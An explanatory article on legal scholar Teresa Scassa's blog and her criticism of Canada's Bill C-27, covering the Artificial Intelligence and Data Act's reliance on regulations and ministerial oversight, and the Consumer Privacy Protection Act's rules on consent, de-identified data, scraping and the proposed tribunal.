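# Teresa Scassa's blog and its critique of Canada's AI and privacy bills

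## The blog, its author and the bill it followed

Teresa Scassa is a Canadian legal scholar who works on privacy, data governance and the regulation of artificial intelligence. She holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy, a federally funded research professorship, at the University of Ottawa. On her blog, she comments on Canadian bills, court decisions and regulators' rulings as they appear. In the summer of 2022 she was writing there about federal Bill C-27, which would have rewritten the country's privacy law for business and created its first general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it never passed.

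### Scholar and adviser

Scassa came to AI law from intellectual property. The older publications on her University of Ottawa profile page, *Teresa Scassa*, are mostly about copyright, patents and trademarks. Their subjects include the public domain, the protection of Olympic symbols before the Vancouver games, and a dispute over rights in the schooner Bluenose II. Articles on privacy first appear there in the mid-2000s, covering radio-frequency tags and border searches of laptops. Her later books include *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* (2021) and *The Future of Open Data* (2022). She earned a first degree in creative writing at Concordia University, then law degrees at McGill and the University of Michigan. According to Irwin Law's author page, *Teresa Scassa*, she co-founded the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology*.

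She also advises the governments whose laws she criticises. She sits on the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which the government launched in 2019 to inform its AI policy. She chairs Ontario's AI Expert Working Group and serves on the provincial privacy commissioner's advisory council. An older biography, Windsor Law's *Ecommerce, Big Data and Consumer Protection Panel*, also lists past seats on the federal Privacy Commissioner's external advisory committee and on a federal committee for open government. Policy Options' author page, *Teresa Scassa*, describes her as a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario.

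### The blog

A typical post works through one document, such as a bill, a judgment, a commissioner's order or a government policy under review. Posts follow the format of a legal case comment, in which the writer sets out what a court decided, asks whether the reasoning holds, and considers what it will mean for the next case. Scassa was publishing case comments in law journals two decades ago, including one on the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling about patents on the Harvard mouse, a genetically modified animal. On the blog she analyses bills in the same way. She covered AIDA by topic, with a post on its purpose and application on 8 August 2022 and another on oversight and enforcement on 29 August. *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), a report on the bill, cites both.

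The site numbers its items, which gives a rough idea of how often Scassa posts. A post from 17 May 2022 is number 354, and one from 29 August is number 365. If every number stands for a published post, she published about one every nine or ten days in that period.

That May post comments on the third review of the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 policy that binds certain federal institutions when they use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. The Dais (2023), a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, cites the post in a submission on AIDA written with a McGill University centre. The post's subject is closely related to Bill C-27, which the government tabled a month later, because AIDA left out federal institutions. In slides for Canadian law librarians in May 2023, Scassa (2023) presented AIDA as applying to business and the Directive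 as applying, in some circumstances, to the federal public sector.

Around the end of 2024 she started a Substack newsletter, and she announces new pieces on Bluesky. The newsletter largely repeats the blog, and one piece carries a note that it appears in both places. One of the first pieces was a comment on *Ali v. Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness*, in which the Federal Court considered what procedural fairness requires when the state automates part of a decision. The title includes the phrase "a more nuanced right to an explanation", meaning the right of a person affected by a decision to learn how the decision-maker reached it. *Ali* concerned that right against public authorities, and Bill C-27 would have created a version of it against private companies.

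In a later post, Scassa asks whether routine facial recognition in shops is becoming a privacy "no-go zone" in Canada, meaning a use of personal information the law treats as inappropriate whatever the company's reasons. The background is an investigation by British Columbia's privacy commissioner, which CAN-TECH Law's *Facial recognition technology is not “appropriate” in the retail context* describes. The commissioner's office surveyed 13 of the province's largest retailers. Twelve replied that they did not use the technology, and the thirteenth, Canadian Tire, referred the office to its 55 independently owned stores. The resulting report largely ruled out using facial recognition to spot "persons of interest" in shops.

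Other posts cover Ontario's plans for a digital health identity and the court challenge to British Columbia's order against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. AI is one of the blog's several subjects, and Scassa usually approaches it through privacy or administrative law.

### What Bill C-27 contained

Canada's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), dates from 2000. Its main duties are oddly placed in a schedule of "fair information principles" that do not read like ordinary legislation. Enforcement is weak. After investigating a complaint, the Privacy Commissioner can only make recommendations, and a complainant who wants a binding result has to go to the Federal Court. The highest fine is $100,000.

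The government first tried to replace it with Bill C-11, which it introduced on 17 November 2020 and which died in August 2021 when Parliament dissolved for an election. Bill C-27 revived most of C-11 and added AIDA. (Bill numbers start again with each new session, so a "Bill C-11" in a text from 2022 or 2023 is probably something else. One MP, in a 2023 debate transcribed on openparliament.ca's *C-27* (2023), called the new bill "Bill C-11, the redo" and then had to warn his colleagues about exactly this.)

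The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes three draft statutes in the bill.

The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) was by far the longest, at 130 sections. It would have turned PIPEDA's principles into ordinary legal duties and kept consent as the default basis for using personal information, with a longer list of exceptions. People would have gained the right to have their data erased and to have automated decisions about them explained. The Privacy Commissioner would have gained the power to issue binding orders. For a few serious breaches, a court could have fined a company up to $25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was higher.

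A second, short statute would have set up a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal of three to six members appointed by the cabinet. The tribunal would have heard appeals from the Commissioner's decisions. It could also have imposed penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, which the Commissioner could only recommend.

AIDA came third, with 41 sections. It covered AI systems in interprovincial and international trade and placed its main duties on those responsible for a "high-impact system". They had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and of "biased output" (roughly, discrimination on grounds that human rights law prohibits), publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister about material harm. The minister could order audits and, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, order a company to stop using a system. The minister could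 also choose an official to help as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would hold only the powers the minister delegated. In practice, "the minister" meant the head of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that had drafted AIDA.

### Statutes and regulations

Much of the argument about the bill concerned what it left to later regulations. These are detailed rules that the cabinet or a minister makes under a power granted by the statute. They bind people just as the statute does, but members of Parliament do not vote on them. Canadian statutes usually give the power to the "Governor in Council", which in practice means the cabinet.

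There are good reasons to legislate this way. A cabinet can update a technical standard in months, while amending a statute may take years, and the preamble to Bill C-27 referred to the need for "an agile regulatory framework". The drawback is that members vote on a law before they know how broadly it will apply.

Both of the bill's main statutes left matters to cabinet regulations, though not to the same extent. Under the CPPA, the cabinet could adjust, for instance, which business activities were exempt from the consent requirement. But the statute itself set out the basic duties, and a company's lawyer could have advised on most of them from the text. Under AIDA, nobody could say which systems met the "high-impact" threshold until the cabinet had set the criteria. AIDA also left the meaning of "material harm" and the whole scheme of administrative penalties to regulations.

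Scassa also examined AIDA at length outside the blog, in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), a peer-reviewed article in the *Canadian Bar Review*. In the abstract, Scassa calls the bill "challenging to fully understand" because so many obligations, and even the definition of high-impact AI, were left to future regulations.

### From tabling to death

A federal bill has to pass the House of Commons and the Senate and then receive royal assent. In the House, the minister tables the text at first reading, which is a formality. At second reading, members debate the bill's principle and vote on sending it to a committee. The committee hears witnesses, takes written briefs, then goes through the bill clause by clause and may amend it. Report stage and third reading follow, then the Senate holds its own readings. If the session ends first (prorogation), any government bill that has not become law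 dies.

Bill C-27, whose official short title is the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, got as far as the committee. The dates from June 2022 onward come from the Parliament of Canada's record of the bill (2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2020 | The government introduces Bill C-11, the first attempt at privacy reform |
| August 2021 | Parliament dissolves and Bill C-11 dies |
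| 16 June 2022 | Industry minister François-Philippe Champagne tables Bill C-27 |
| 4 November 2022 | Second-reading debate opens |
| 24 April 2023 | The House approves the bill in principle and sends it to committee |
| 26 September 2023 | The House industry committee (INDU) holds its first meeting on the bill |
| 26 September 2024 | The committee holds its last meeting on the bill |
| 6 January 2025 | The session ends and the bill dies |

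When the debate opened, Michael Walsh of the law firm Gowling WLG reported that the opposition parties accepted the bill's principle but had many concerns and wanted a thorough study in committee. The bill won both recorded votes at second reading, by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The committee then met on it 34 times within a year but never sent it back to the House, for reasons that were partly political and partly to do with AIDA itself.

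### Who used her work

AIDA attracted little notice at first. On 19 August 2022, Klein (2022) remarked in *Notes from the IAPP Canada Managing Director, Aug. 19, 2022*, a newsletter for privacy professionals, that he was not seeing much lively discussion of it in those circles, where the CPPA was getting most of the attention. Scassa published one of her two AIDA posts before that date and the other after it. Other early critics included the journalist and economist Erica Ifill, who wrote about the bill within a week of its tabling, and Mardi Witzel, who published an essay on AIDA with CIGI in the same month as Scassa's posts. Still, people writing about AIDA that autumn had few legal commentaries to draw on, which probably explains part of the blog's reach.

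The clearest case is the report by Tessono and colleagues, six researchers working with centres at Toronto Metropolitan, McGill and Princeton universities. They open their argument by crediting Scassa with the point that, before the bill appeared, the only public hints of it were mentions of a new data commissioner in the 2021 budget and the minister's mandate letter, neither of which described the law this commissioner would serve. They cite her again on gaps in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. They also draw on her academic work as well as the blog, citing her 2019 journal article to argue that the Privacy Commissioner needs stronger powers.

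When Tessono and colleagues wrote the same report, the only consultation on AIDA they knew of was with the government's AI advisory council, on which Scassa sits. They found no public record of how those meetings ran or what members raised, so outsiders cannot tell whether she took part or what she said. Her seat is some reason to think she knew the bill well, but it does not make her posts the council's opinion.

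Advocacy groups consulted Scassa directly. *Not Fit For Purpose* (2023), a summary of a report by the Centre for Digital Rights, a Canadian non-profit, makes more than 40 recommendations, including scrapping the proposed tribunal and sending AIDA "back to the drawing board". According to a footnote, the professors the group mainly consulted were Scassa, Colin Bennett and Andrew Clement. This shows that the group valued her advice, but it does not say who suggested which recommendation, so the document cannot be taken as a statement of her own views.

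Reporters also asked Scassa for comment. Champagne eventually proposed amendments that would specify the classes of system AIDA covered, including tools used by employers, police and the courts. *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*, an article in the Canadian business news outlet The Logic, quoted Scassa's reply: "That still leaves the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation."

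## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The criticism Scassa made to The Logic of AIDA's "structure and approach" applies to the whole act. She set out her case against it in her *Canadian Bar Review* article, which she published on 25 May 2023, a month after the House sent Bill C-27 to committee.

### What companies would have had to do

AIDA as tabled applied to anyone who designed, developed or supplied an AI system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Clause 7 required all of them to assess whether their system was high-impact. Clause 6 required those who handled anonymized data (personal information with identifying details removed) to have measures for anonymizing and managing it.

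For high-impact systems, the bill required companies to reduce risks (clause 8), monitor whether their safeguards worked (clause 9), publish a description of the system (clause 11) and report material harm (clause 12). Clause 10 dealt with record-keeping.

A company that broke these rules could face an administrative monetary penalty, which needs no criminal trial. It could instead be prosecuted and fined up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher, unless it proved due diligence. AIDA also created crimes such as knowingly using illegally obtained personal information to build an AI system, or recklessly releasing a system that later caused serious harm. A company could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue for these crimes, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi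 and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces all these clauses with the later amendments.

### A bill without consultation

Scassa calls the lack of consultation on AIDA "a major problem" and contrasts it with PIPEDA, which Parliament built around a privacy code that business and other interested groups had already negotiated. Tessono and colleagues knew of only one consultation on AIDA, with the federal AI advisory council, and Scassa points out that the council's mandate did not include advice on regulating AI. Michael Geist (2023), a fellow law professor at the University of Ottawa, also objected that the bill "never received a full public consultation" and wanted the government to start over.

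The government replied that it had listened since tabling the bill. In a letter to the INDU committee, Champagne (2023) acknowledged "extensive constructive feedback" and offered amendments in response. Such feedback can improve individual clauses, but it comes too late to settle whether Canada needed one general AI law or stronger powers for existing regulators, which is the discussion Scassa wanted. One committee witness, in testimony on openparliament.ca, agreed that the process had been "problematic" but thought regulation too important to delay for that reason.

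### What the regulations would decide

Clause 5(1) defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria set in regulations, and clause 36(b) let the cabinet write those criteria. Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader, called this a tautology in the House and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (openparliament.ca).

Scassa's list of the matters that AIDA left to the cabinet or the minister takes up nearly two pages of her article. A hypothetical example shows the practical effect. Suppose a company in Winnipeg trains software on anonymized records of past hires to rank job applicants, and sells it to employers in several provinces. It is clear from the bill itself that AIDA applies, because the software uses machine learning to make recommendations from data about human activities, which makes it an AI system, and the company trades across provincial borders. After that, the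 company's lawyer finds that the necessary regulations are missing at every step.

| Question for the company | Clause | What a regulation had still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Has it handled the old hiring records properly? | 6 | The measures for anonymized data (36(c)) |
| Is the software high-impact? | 5(1), 7 | The criteria (36(b)) and the method of assessment (36(d)) |
| Is a ranking that disadvantages women "biased output"? | 5(1) | What counts as a justification (36(a)) |
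| Are its safeguards and monitoring good enough? | 8, 9 | How to establish the measures (36(c)) |
| What records must it keep? | 10 | Their content (37(a)) |
| What must it publish? | 11 | Timing, manner and any items beyond those in the clause (37(b)) |
| Must it report that the software wrongly rejected someone? | 12 | The meaning of "material harm" (36(e)) and the form of notice (37(c)) |
| Who may audit it? | 15 | The auditor's qualifications (36(f)) |
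| What penalty could it face without a prosecution? | 29 | Which breaches count, the amounts and the appeals (29(4)) |

Clause 30 set the maximum fine a court could impose, so the company knew that amount, but it did not know whether most of the duties enforced by that fine applied to it.

The company would not have had to comply with unfinished rules, because clause 41 let the cabinet choose when the act took effect and no system could meet the definition of high-impact until the criteria existed. But the company could not plan, and members of Parliament were voting on an AI law without knowing whether it covered hiring software. Scassa calls the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque" and worries that parts of it might never take effect. She points to Canada's anti-spam law, under which people still could not sue spammers 12 years after enactment, a delay she blames on regulations that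 nobody had drafted.

Barry Sookman (2023), a Toronto technology lawyer, also objected that AIDA left the obligations for AI systems to future regulations. He compares AI to electricity and feared that bad rules would hold it back, whereas Scassa, a privacy scholar, worried about weak oversight. Critics with such different concerns rarely want the same bill, so their agreement is good evidence that the drafting was at fault, whatever one thinks AI law should achieve.

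### The companion document and the amendments

The government tried to fill the gaps twice in 2023, first with a guide to the bill that had no legal force and would not have bound later cabinets. The guide, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, described AIDA as "the first step towards a new regulatory system". According to Sookman's *Government proposals to amend AIDA* (2023), the government accepted in the guide that it needed factors for deciding which classes of system could be high-impact. The law firm Dentons found the guide of some help to organisations struggling to work out whether AIDA would affect them.

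The amendments were a more serious repair. Champagne described them to the INDU committee on 26 September 2023, the committee demanded drafts, and on 28 November he sent the full text for AIDA. Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule to the act. There were seven classes:

- employment decisions
- decisions about access to services, their cost and their priority
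- biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The amendments also divided duties among those who develop a model, those who put a system on the market and those who run it. They added rules for general-purpose systems, meaning AI designed for use in many fields, and required any AI system that a person might mistake for a human to identify itself as AI.

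The first class named recruitment and hiring, so the Winnipeg company would now have known that it was selling a high-impact system, but its duties were still unclear. The amended clause 10 listed eight requirements for putting such a system on the market. Six referred expressly to regulations, and a seventh did so through another clause. Only the duty to test the safeguards did not refer to regulations. The cabinet could also have removed hiring from the schedule by regulation, after considering a list of factors.

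The amendments would have narrowed one of the company's duties, that of reporting harm. Clause 12 as tabled required notice of material harm, which the law firm BLG (2022) read as including economic loss. A qualified applicant rejected by the software might have suffered such a loss. The amended bill required a report only for "serious harm", or for safeguards that failed to prevent it. It did not define the term, and Champagne's examples were death and bodily harm. Unless a regulation widened the meaning, the company might never have had to report software that rejected qualified women for years.

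Witnesses differed over how much the new text had fixed. One, on openparliament.ca, called the list of classes "a good start" but found its definitions a little too broad. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, acknowledged that the government's intentions were now clearer but devoted the article to the remaining problems.

### What makes regulation agile

The government defended its reliance on regulations as agile. Scassa traces the term to software development, where the *Agile Manifesto* of 2001 placed responding to change above following a plan. She also discusses a 2020 World Economic Forum report on agile regulation, which describes a cycle of learning and adjustment as a technology develops. One of the tools is a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Britain's privacy regulator has one, as do Canada's securities regulators.

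All of this requires a regulator, and AIDA did not create one. Scassa accuses the government of moving rule-making from Parliament to the cabinet and calling the result agile. She quotes the Forum's remark that a more rigid framework "need not necessarily be a barrier to agility". AIDA also made little use of the softer instruments the Forum recommends. It let the minister issue guidelines but did not provide for codes of practice, although the CPPA, in the same bill, did.

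The government had reason to want a law it could update quickly. ChatGPT came out five months after Champagne tabled the bill, and a cabinet that controlled the criteria could have covered such systems without going back to Parliament. But the government could have drafted AIDA in 2022 to be both specific and easy to update. Champagne's later amendments did this by listing the seven classes in the act and letting the cabinet change them, a technique he noted the *Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act* also uses. The need for flexibility therefore does not explain why the original bill had so little content.

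Scassa also suspected that the government planned to use technical standards to supply the details of the regulations, for example on anonymization or auditors' qualifications. Standards bodies consult, but the members of the Digital Governance Council, one of the main Canadian bodies in this area, are mainly large companies. For rules on bias and discrimination, she wanted a process that better represented the people such rules protect.

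### The minister as promoter and regulator

AIDA would have given oversight to the minister responsible for ISED, whose mandate letter included supporting AI innovation and research. The minister would have written some of the regulations, ordered audits and decided when a product had to come off the market. He would therefore have regulated the same companies he was supposed to help grow.

Scassa objected that the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner would not be independent. Unlike other federal commissioners, who have their own agencies and statutory powers, this one would have been a senior official in the responsible minister's department, without security of tenure. The bill also allowed for an advisory committee, but it set no rules for who should sit on the committee and let the minister decide whether to publish its advice.

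Champagne reported that many stakeholders found the minister's powers too broad and the commissioner's role unclear, and that some saw the same conflict of interest as Scassa. Of all her criticisms, the amendments did the most to address this one. The statute would have given the commissioner investigative powers directly, including powers to enter business premises and test systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse in writing. But the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED and reported to the minister, who could have left the post empty and used its powers himself. Only the minister, who was not independent, could have ordered a company to withdraw a system.

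### Whose harms count

In slides for law librarians, Scassa described AIDA as *ex ante* risk regulation, meaning rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Lawsuits and human rights complaints are *ex post*, or after the fact. In the article she draws on the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski to explain the case for acting early. Someone harmed by an AI system will often struggle to prove what caused the harm, because the software is complex and the company can plead trade secrets. Early rules can change a system's design before anyone has to sue.

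Scassa accepts that risk regulation probably suits AI, but she shares Kaminski's concern that it involves choices that are easy to miss. Treating discrimination as a risk means expecting some of it and weighing it against the benefits. AIDA did not ban any type of AI system, whereas the European Union's draft AI Act banned several.

AIDA also defined harm narrowly, as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, by contrast, covers the rights and well-being of communities and the sustainability of ecosystems. Scassa adds that some bias shows up only in the aggregate. In the hiring example, a rejected woman cannot tell whether her sex affected her ranking, but the results for ten thousand applicants might show that it did. AIDA also gave her no right to complain.

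The criticism is partly right. Scassa says the definition of harm favours harms that are easy to quantify, so it fits property damage well but psychological harm badly. The bill also dealt with "biased output" separately from harm, and its definition of that term covered indirect discrimination, which people commonly prove with group statistics. A company that took clause 8 seriously would have had to look at its ten thousand applicants. AIDA left out collective harm unrelated to a prohibited ground of discrimination, such as damage to elections or to a local economy.

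The amendments only partly closed this gap. The cabinet would have had to consider effects on society and human rights before changing the schedule, but the definition of harm and companies' duty to mitigate "harm or biased output" stayed the same. In its brief to the committee, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund asked Parliament to widen both definitions, which it thought too narrow to protect equality. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield also said in testimony on openparliament.ca that AIDA focused on individual harms. She was thinking of AI agents that would soon buy, sell and run websites on their own, a problem that checking products one by one does not address.

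Sookman, by contrast, objected that AIDA's definition set no threshold for how serious a risk had to be, whereas a draft of the EU act defined risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. His view and Scassa's are partly compatible, because a law could ignore trivial risks to individuals and still count serious risks to groups.

### The limits of Ottawa's reach

Some of AIDA's gaps came from Canada's constitution, which divides legislative power between Ottawa and the provinces. No head of federal power covers AI as such, so the drafters relied mainly on the federal power over trade and commerce, and the act applied only to international and interprovincial business. A company that built and sold its software within one province would not have been covered. PIPEDA, by contrast, covers commercial activity inside a province unless the province has a similar law of its own. Dentons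 noted that the companion document did not explain how AIDA would fit with provincial AI laws.

Scassa also argues that AIDA's crimes, which seem to be based on the federal criminal law power, apply only to interprovincial trade. The text does not support this. The trade limit is in the part of AIDA that regulates business, while the crimes, in clauses 38 and 39, apply to "every person" and do not mention trade. A company that knowingly trained a model on stolen personal data could have committed an offence even if it never sold anything outside its province.

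Other gaps in AIDA were deliberate. Clause 3 exempted federal institutions and any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Scassa observes that this covered far more than weapons and spying. The defence department had made news by using AI to help with hiring, for example, and AIDA would not have covered its use of such a tool. The EU draft, by contrast, exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes.

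Champagne replied that the *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms* already binds government, that the Directive covers federal automated decisions, and that AIDA would still apply to companies that sell systems to police forces and courts. The last point matters because governments buy much of their software. The appeal to the Charter is weaker, because people enforce it mostly in court after a violation, and the argument for AIDA was that such remedies come too late for AI. The Directive does apply before a violation occurs, but the government can change it without Parliament's approval. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, wanted AIDA extended to the public sector, and also wanted a statutory definition of "high-impact" and an independent regulator.

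### Scrap, amend or wait

CIPPIC thought Parliament could make those changes to the existing bill, but Scassa concluded that Canada should "scrap the AIDA" and begin a proper consultation. To avoid leaving AI unregulated in the meantime, she proposed more money and powers for the privacy, competition and human rights commissioners and for the regulators of transport, health and finance. She also wanted Ottawa to work out common norms with the provinces and to consider an independent agency for a scheme like AIDA's.

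The amendments did not change Scassa's mind, largely because AIDA would still have left most of the detail to the cabinet, kept enforcement within ISED and exempted the federal government. When Champagne said that Canada could be the first country with a framework for AI, Scassa told The Logic that there was "no prize" for being first and called instead for a "broad national conversation".

Champagne thought delay was the greater danger. He wrote to the committee that AI would spread through the economy without rules, that expectations would then be hard to change, and that uncertainty would drive investors away. A witness on openparliament.ca also saw a chance to move quickly if Parliament adjusted the amendments. Sookman (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the competition for investment, advising Canada to wait and follow larger trading partners such as the United States and Britain.

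The case for urgency depends on how soon AIDA would have protected anyone. Most of its duties needed regulations first, which Geist expected to take years, and the amendments gave systems already on the market a further grace period, also to be set by regulation. Passing the bill in 2023 would have started work on the regulations but put few rules into force. The national consultation and subsequent new bill that Scassa proposed would also have taken years, and she offered no timetable. Her proposal to strengthen existing regulators could have moved faster, since those bodies already had staff and legal powers.

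## The Consumer Privacy Protection Act and the governance of data

Scassa wanted to strengthen the Privacy Commissioner, among other regulators. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), the first statute in Bill C-27, would have expanded the Commissioner's powers. The CPPA also mattered directly to AI because many AI systems learn from records about people. A privacy law determines which of those records a company may collect, whether it may reuse them to train a model, and what people may ask once the model has made a decision about them. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor and former director of CIPPIC, told the INDU committee that the CPPA would govern the data going into AI systems, while AIDA would govern how companies used the systems.

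Scassa testified at the same meeting, on 26 October 2023. *Evidence* (2023), the official transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, shows that she offered to answer questions on AIDA but spent her five minutes on the CPPA. She later told members that the government had rewritten PIPEDA instead of amending it, and had carried over many provisions word for word while changing the concepts around them. She expected people to keep finding the resulting problems for years.

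### Consent and implied consent

Under section 15, a company would normally have needed a person's consent, which required explaining in plain language what it was collecting, why, and with what foreseeable consequences. Charland and colleagues set out the exceptions in section 18. Some covered routine business activities, such as supplying a product the customer had asked for or keeping a network secure. A broader one, section 18(3), let a company collect or use personal information without the person's knowledge if it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any adverse effect on that person. The company had to assess those effects in writing and take steps to reduce them. The use also had to be one a reasonable person would expect, and its purpose could not be to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.

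Scassa objected to section 15(5), which kept implied consent from PIPEDA. It would have let a company infer that someone had agreed, taking into account how sensitive the information was and what the person would reasonably expect. PIPEDA needed implied consent, she said, because it had no legitimate-interest exception. The CPPA would have had both, so a company that disliked the exception's conditions in section 18(3) could claim implied consent instead. She proposed deleting implied consent, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not accept, and did not ask the committee to remove the legitimate-interest exception.

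Suppose a grocery chain wants to train a model on loyalty-card records to find out which offers make each customer spend more. It cannot rely on section 18(3), because it is trying to influence what people buy. But it could argue under section 15(5) that anyone who signs up for a loyalty card expects personalised offers and has therefore agreed.

The bill partly addressed this. As Geist told the same meeting, it said that relying on implied consent for a legitimate-interest activity "is not appropriate", though a company that did so faced no penalty. The grocery chain could also argue that its plan fails the conditions in section 18(3), so it isn't a legitimate-interest activity and the restriction doesn't apply. The deletion Scassa proposed would have removed the argument.

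Brenda McPhail, who ran a public policy programme at McMaster University, wanted to delete section 18(3) as well, because it let a company judge whether its own interest outweighed the harm to others. Krishnamurthy was more favourable. As far as he knew, legitimate interest was the main legal basis on which companies in Europe acquired training data for AI, but European law attached stronger protections to it. If Canadian developers had also relied on it, the legitimate interest exception, which Scassa was willing to keep, would have mattered more to AI than the one she wanted to delete.

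### De-identified and anonymized data

A company could also avoid needing consent by altering the data. Under the CPPA, information was de-identified if it no longer identified anyone directly, though some risk of identification remained. A customer file with names removed but postal codes and birth dates left in might qualify. To anonymize information, a company had to change it irreversibly so that nobody could identify a person from it by any means.

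Section 21 let companies use de-identified information for internal research, analysis and development without consent. That could have covered much AI work. One witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that de-identified data is often enough to train a machine learning model. Section 6(5) excluded anonymized data from the statute, and AIDA's rules for it depended on regulations. In The Hill Times that July, Scassa (2023) argued that anonymized data needed a more complete policy than a "backdoor" out of privacy law. McPhail told the committee that if the statute did not apply to anonymized data, the Commissioner could not inspect how a company had anonymized it.

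The same problem affected the new right to deletion in section 55. A company could "dispose of" someone's information by anonymizing it, and McPhail doubted that people who asked for deletion would expect the company to keep using their data in another form. The company could also refuse some requests, for example if it had already scheduled the data for deletion. *Getting Personal* (Schwanen, 2023) cites Scassa's July 2022 blog posts, among other sources, for a group of proposals that included cutting back these exceptions. Daniel Schwanen, vice-president of research at the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, opposed the proposals.

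Section 39 was the clearest example of the careless copying Scassa described. It would have let companies disclose de-identified information, without consent, to bodies such as government institutions, hospitals and universities for "socially beneficial purposes". These included health, public infrastructure, the environment and anything else the regulations added. The drafters took the section verbatim from Bill C-11, where, Scassa pointed out, "de-identified" had roughly the meaning that Bill C-27 gave to "anonymized". Under the new definition, the same wording would have let companies share data that was easier to trace back to a person.

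Scassa thought such sharing could be useful but wanted people to be able to find out about it. Her example was the Public Health Agency of Canada's use of data on Canadians' movements, which another Commons committee had investigated. She asked that companies notify the Commissioner in writing, and ideally the public too. She also asked for a data-sharing agreement for each disclosure, with a copy for the Commissioner.

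Some of those who favoured wider sharing would have accepted similar conditions. The witness who spoke about machine learning wanted to let private companies exchange data for socially beneficial research, and suggested impact assessments, contracts and advance notice to the Commissioner. Adam Kardash of the Canadian Anonymization Network, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, also proposed extra protections for section 39. *We need a 21st century framework for 21st century problems*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, raises a more basic objection, treating the reliance on de-identification in sections 21 and 39 as a major problem in itself. Scassa's amendments would have made disclosures under section 39 visible but would not have changed what companies could do internally under section 21.

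### Data on the open internet

Section 51 allowed a company to collect personal information without consent if it was publicly available and "specified by the regulations". Scassa gave the example of Clearview AI, which built its facial recognition database from photographs it scraped, or copied automatically, from websites. The Commissioner's position is that information on social media is not publicly available in this legal sense. But the new tribunal could have rejected that position, and the cabinet could have changed the rule by regulation.

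Scassa's objection is much like the one she made to AIDA, that Parliament was leaving a central question to the cabinet. This problem was easier to solve because regulations under PIPEDA already listed the kinds of information that counted as publicly available. She proposed updating that list and moving it into the statute, so that nobody could harvest personal data from the internet except in circumstances Parliament had approved. The committee's chair asked her to send a draft.

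### The tribunal

Scassa and Geist disagreed about the tribunal. When a PIPEDA case moves from the Privacy Commissioner to the Federal Court, the court starts over. Geist thought this encouraged companies to fight difficult cases. He expected judges to defer more to an expert tribunal, and told members to measure delay by how long a complainant waits for a final, binding result. The dispute over Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that misused Facebook users' data for political campaigns, was still in the courts.

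Scassa replied that Parliament could simply tell the court not to start again. She also noted that companies could have appealed both the Commissioner's orders and the non-binding findings to the tribunal. Her main worry was that the tribunal might have left Canada with two interpretations of similar rules. The federal Commissioner often investigates jointly with the commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, and they try to agree on what their laws mean. After a joint finding, the tribunal might have overruled only the federal Commissioner.

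A witness at another meeting, in testimony on openparliament.ca, estimated from experience with the Competition Tribunal that the extra step would add a year to a year and a half to a case. Supporters defended the tribunal partly on grounds of fairness. Two days before Scassa appeared, a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that the Commissioner could act as prosecutor but that an arm's-length body should decide on violations and penalties. That is a reasonable demand when fines can reach 3% of global revenue. It supports an independent decision on penalties, but it hardly justifies letting companies appeal non-binding findings.

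### Privacy as a human right

Removing implied consent would have made the CPPA stricter, but it would still have relied heavily on people reading and accepting a company's terms. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Data Protection in Canada*, Scassa argues that this model no longer works. She based the chapter on research that the Privacy Commissioner's office funded in early 2019, before the government tabled either reform bill.

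Her first, practical reason is that people face too many requests for consent and too many privacy policies they cannot understand, and they often lose the service if they refuse. Companies may not know when they collect data how they will later use it, so even a careful reader cannot judge the consequences. Consent, which people give once, creates an "illusion of control".

Her second reason is that some harms fall on groups. No individual can consent to such harms on everyone's behalf. A company can, for example, use data about some people to profile others who never agreed to it. Scassa writes that the most important harm in the Cambridge Analytica affair was the manipulation of voters, which damaged democracy as well as the people whose data the firm had taken.

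PIPEDA mentions a right to privacy, but the same section sets it against organizations' need to use personal information. The GDPR also allows for business needs, but its 173 introductory recitals refer repeatedly to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the right to a fair trial. Scassa thinks this affects how people read the operative rules. A European company that claims a legitimate interest must weigh it against the human rights of the people affected, whereas the CPPA used the term "adverse effect".

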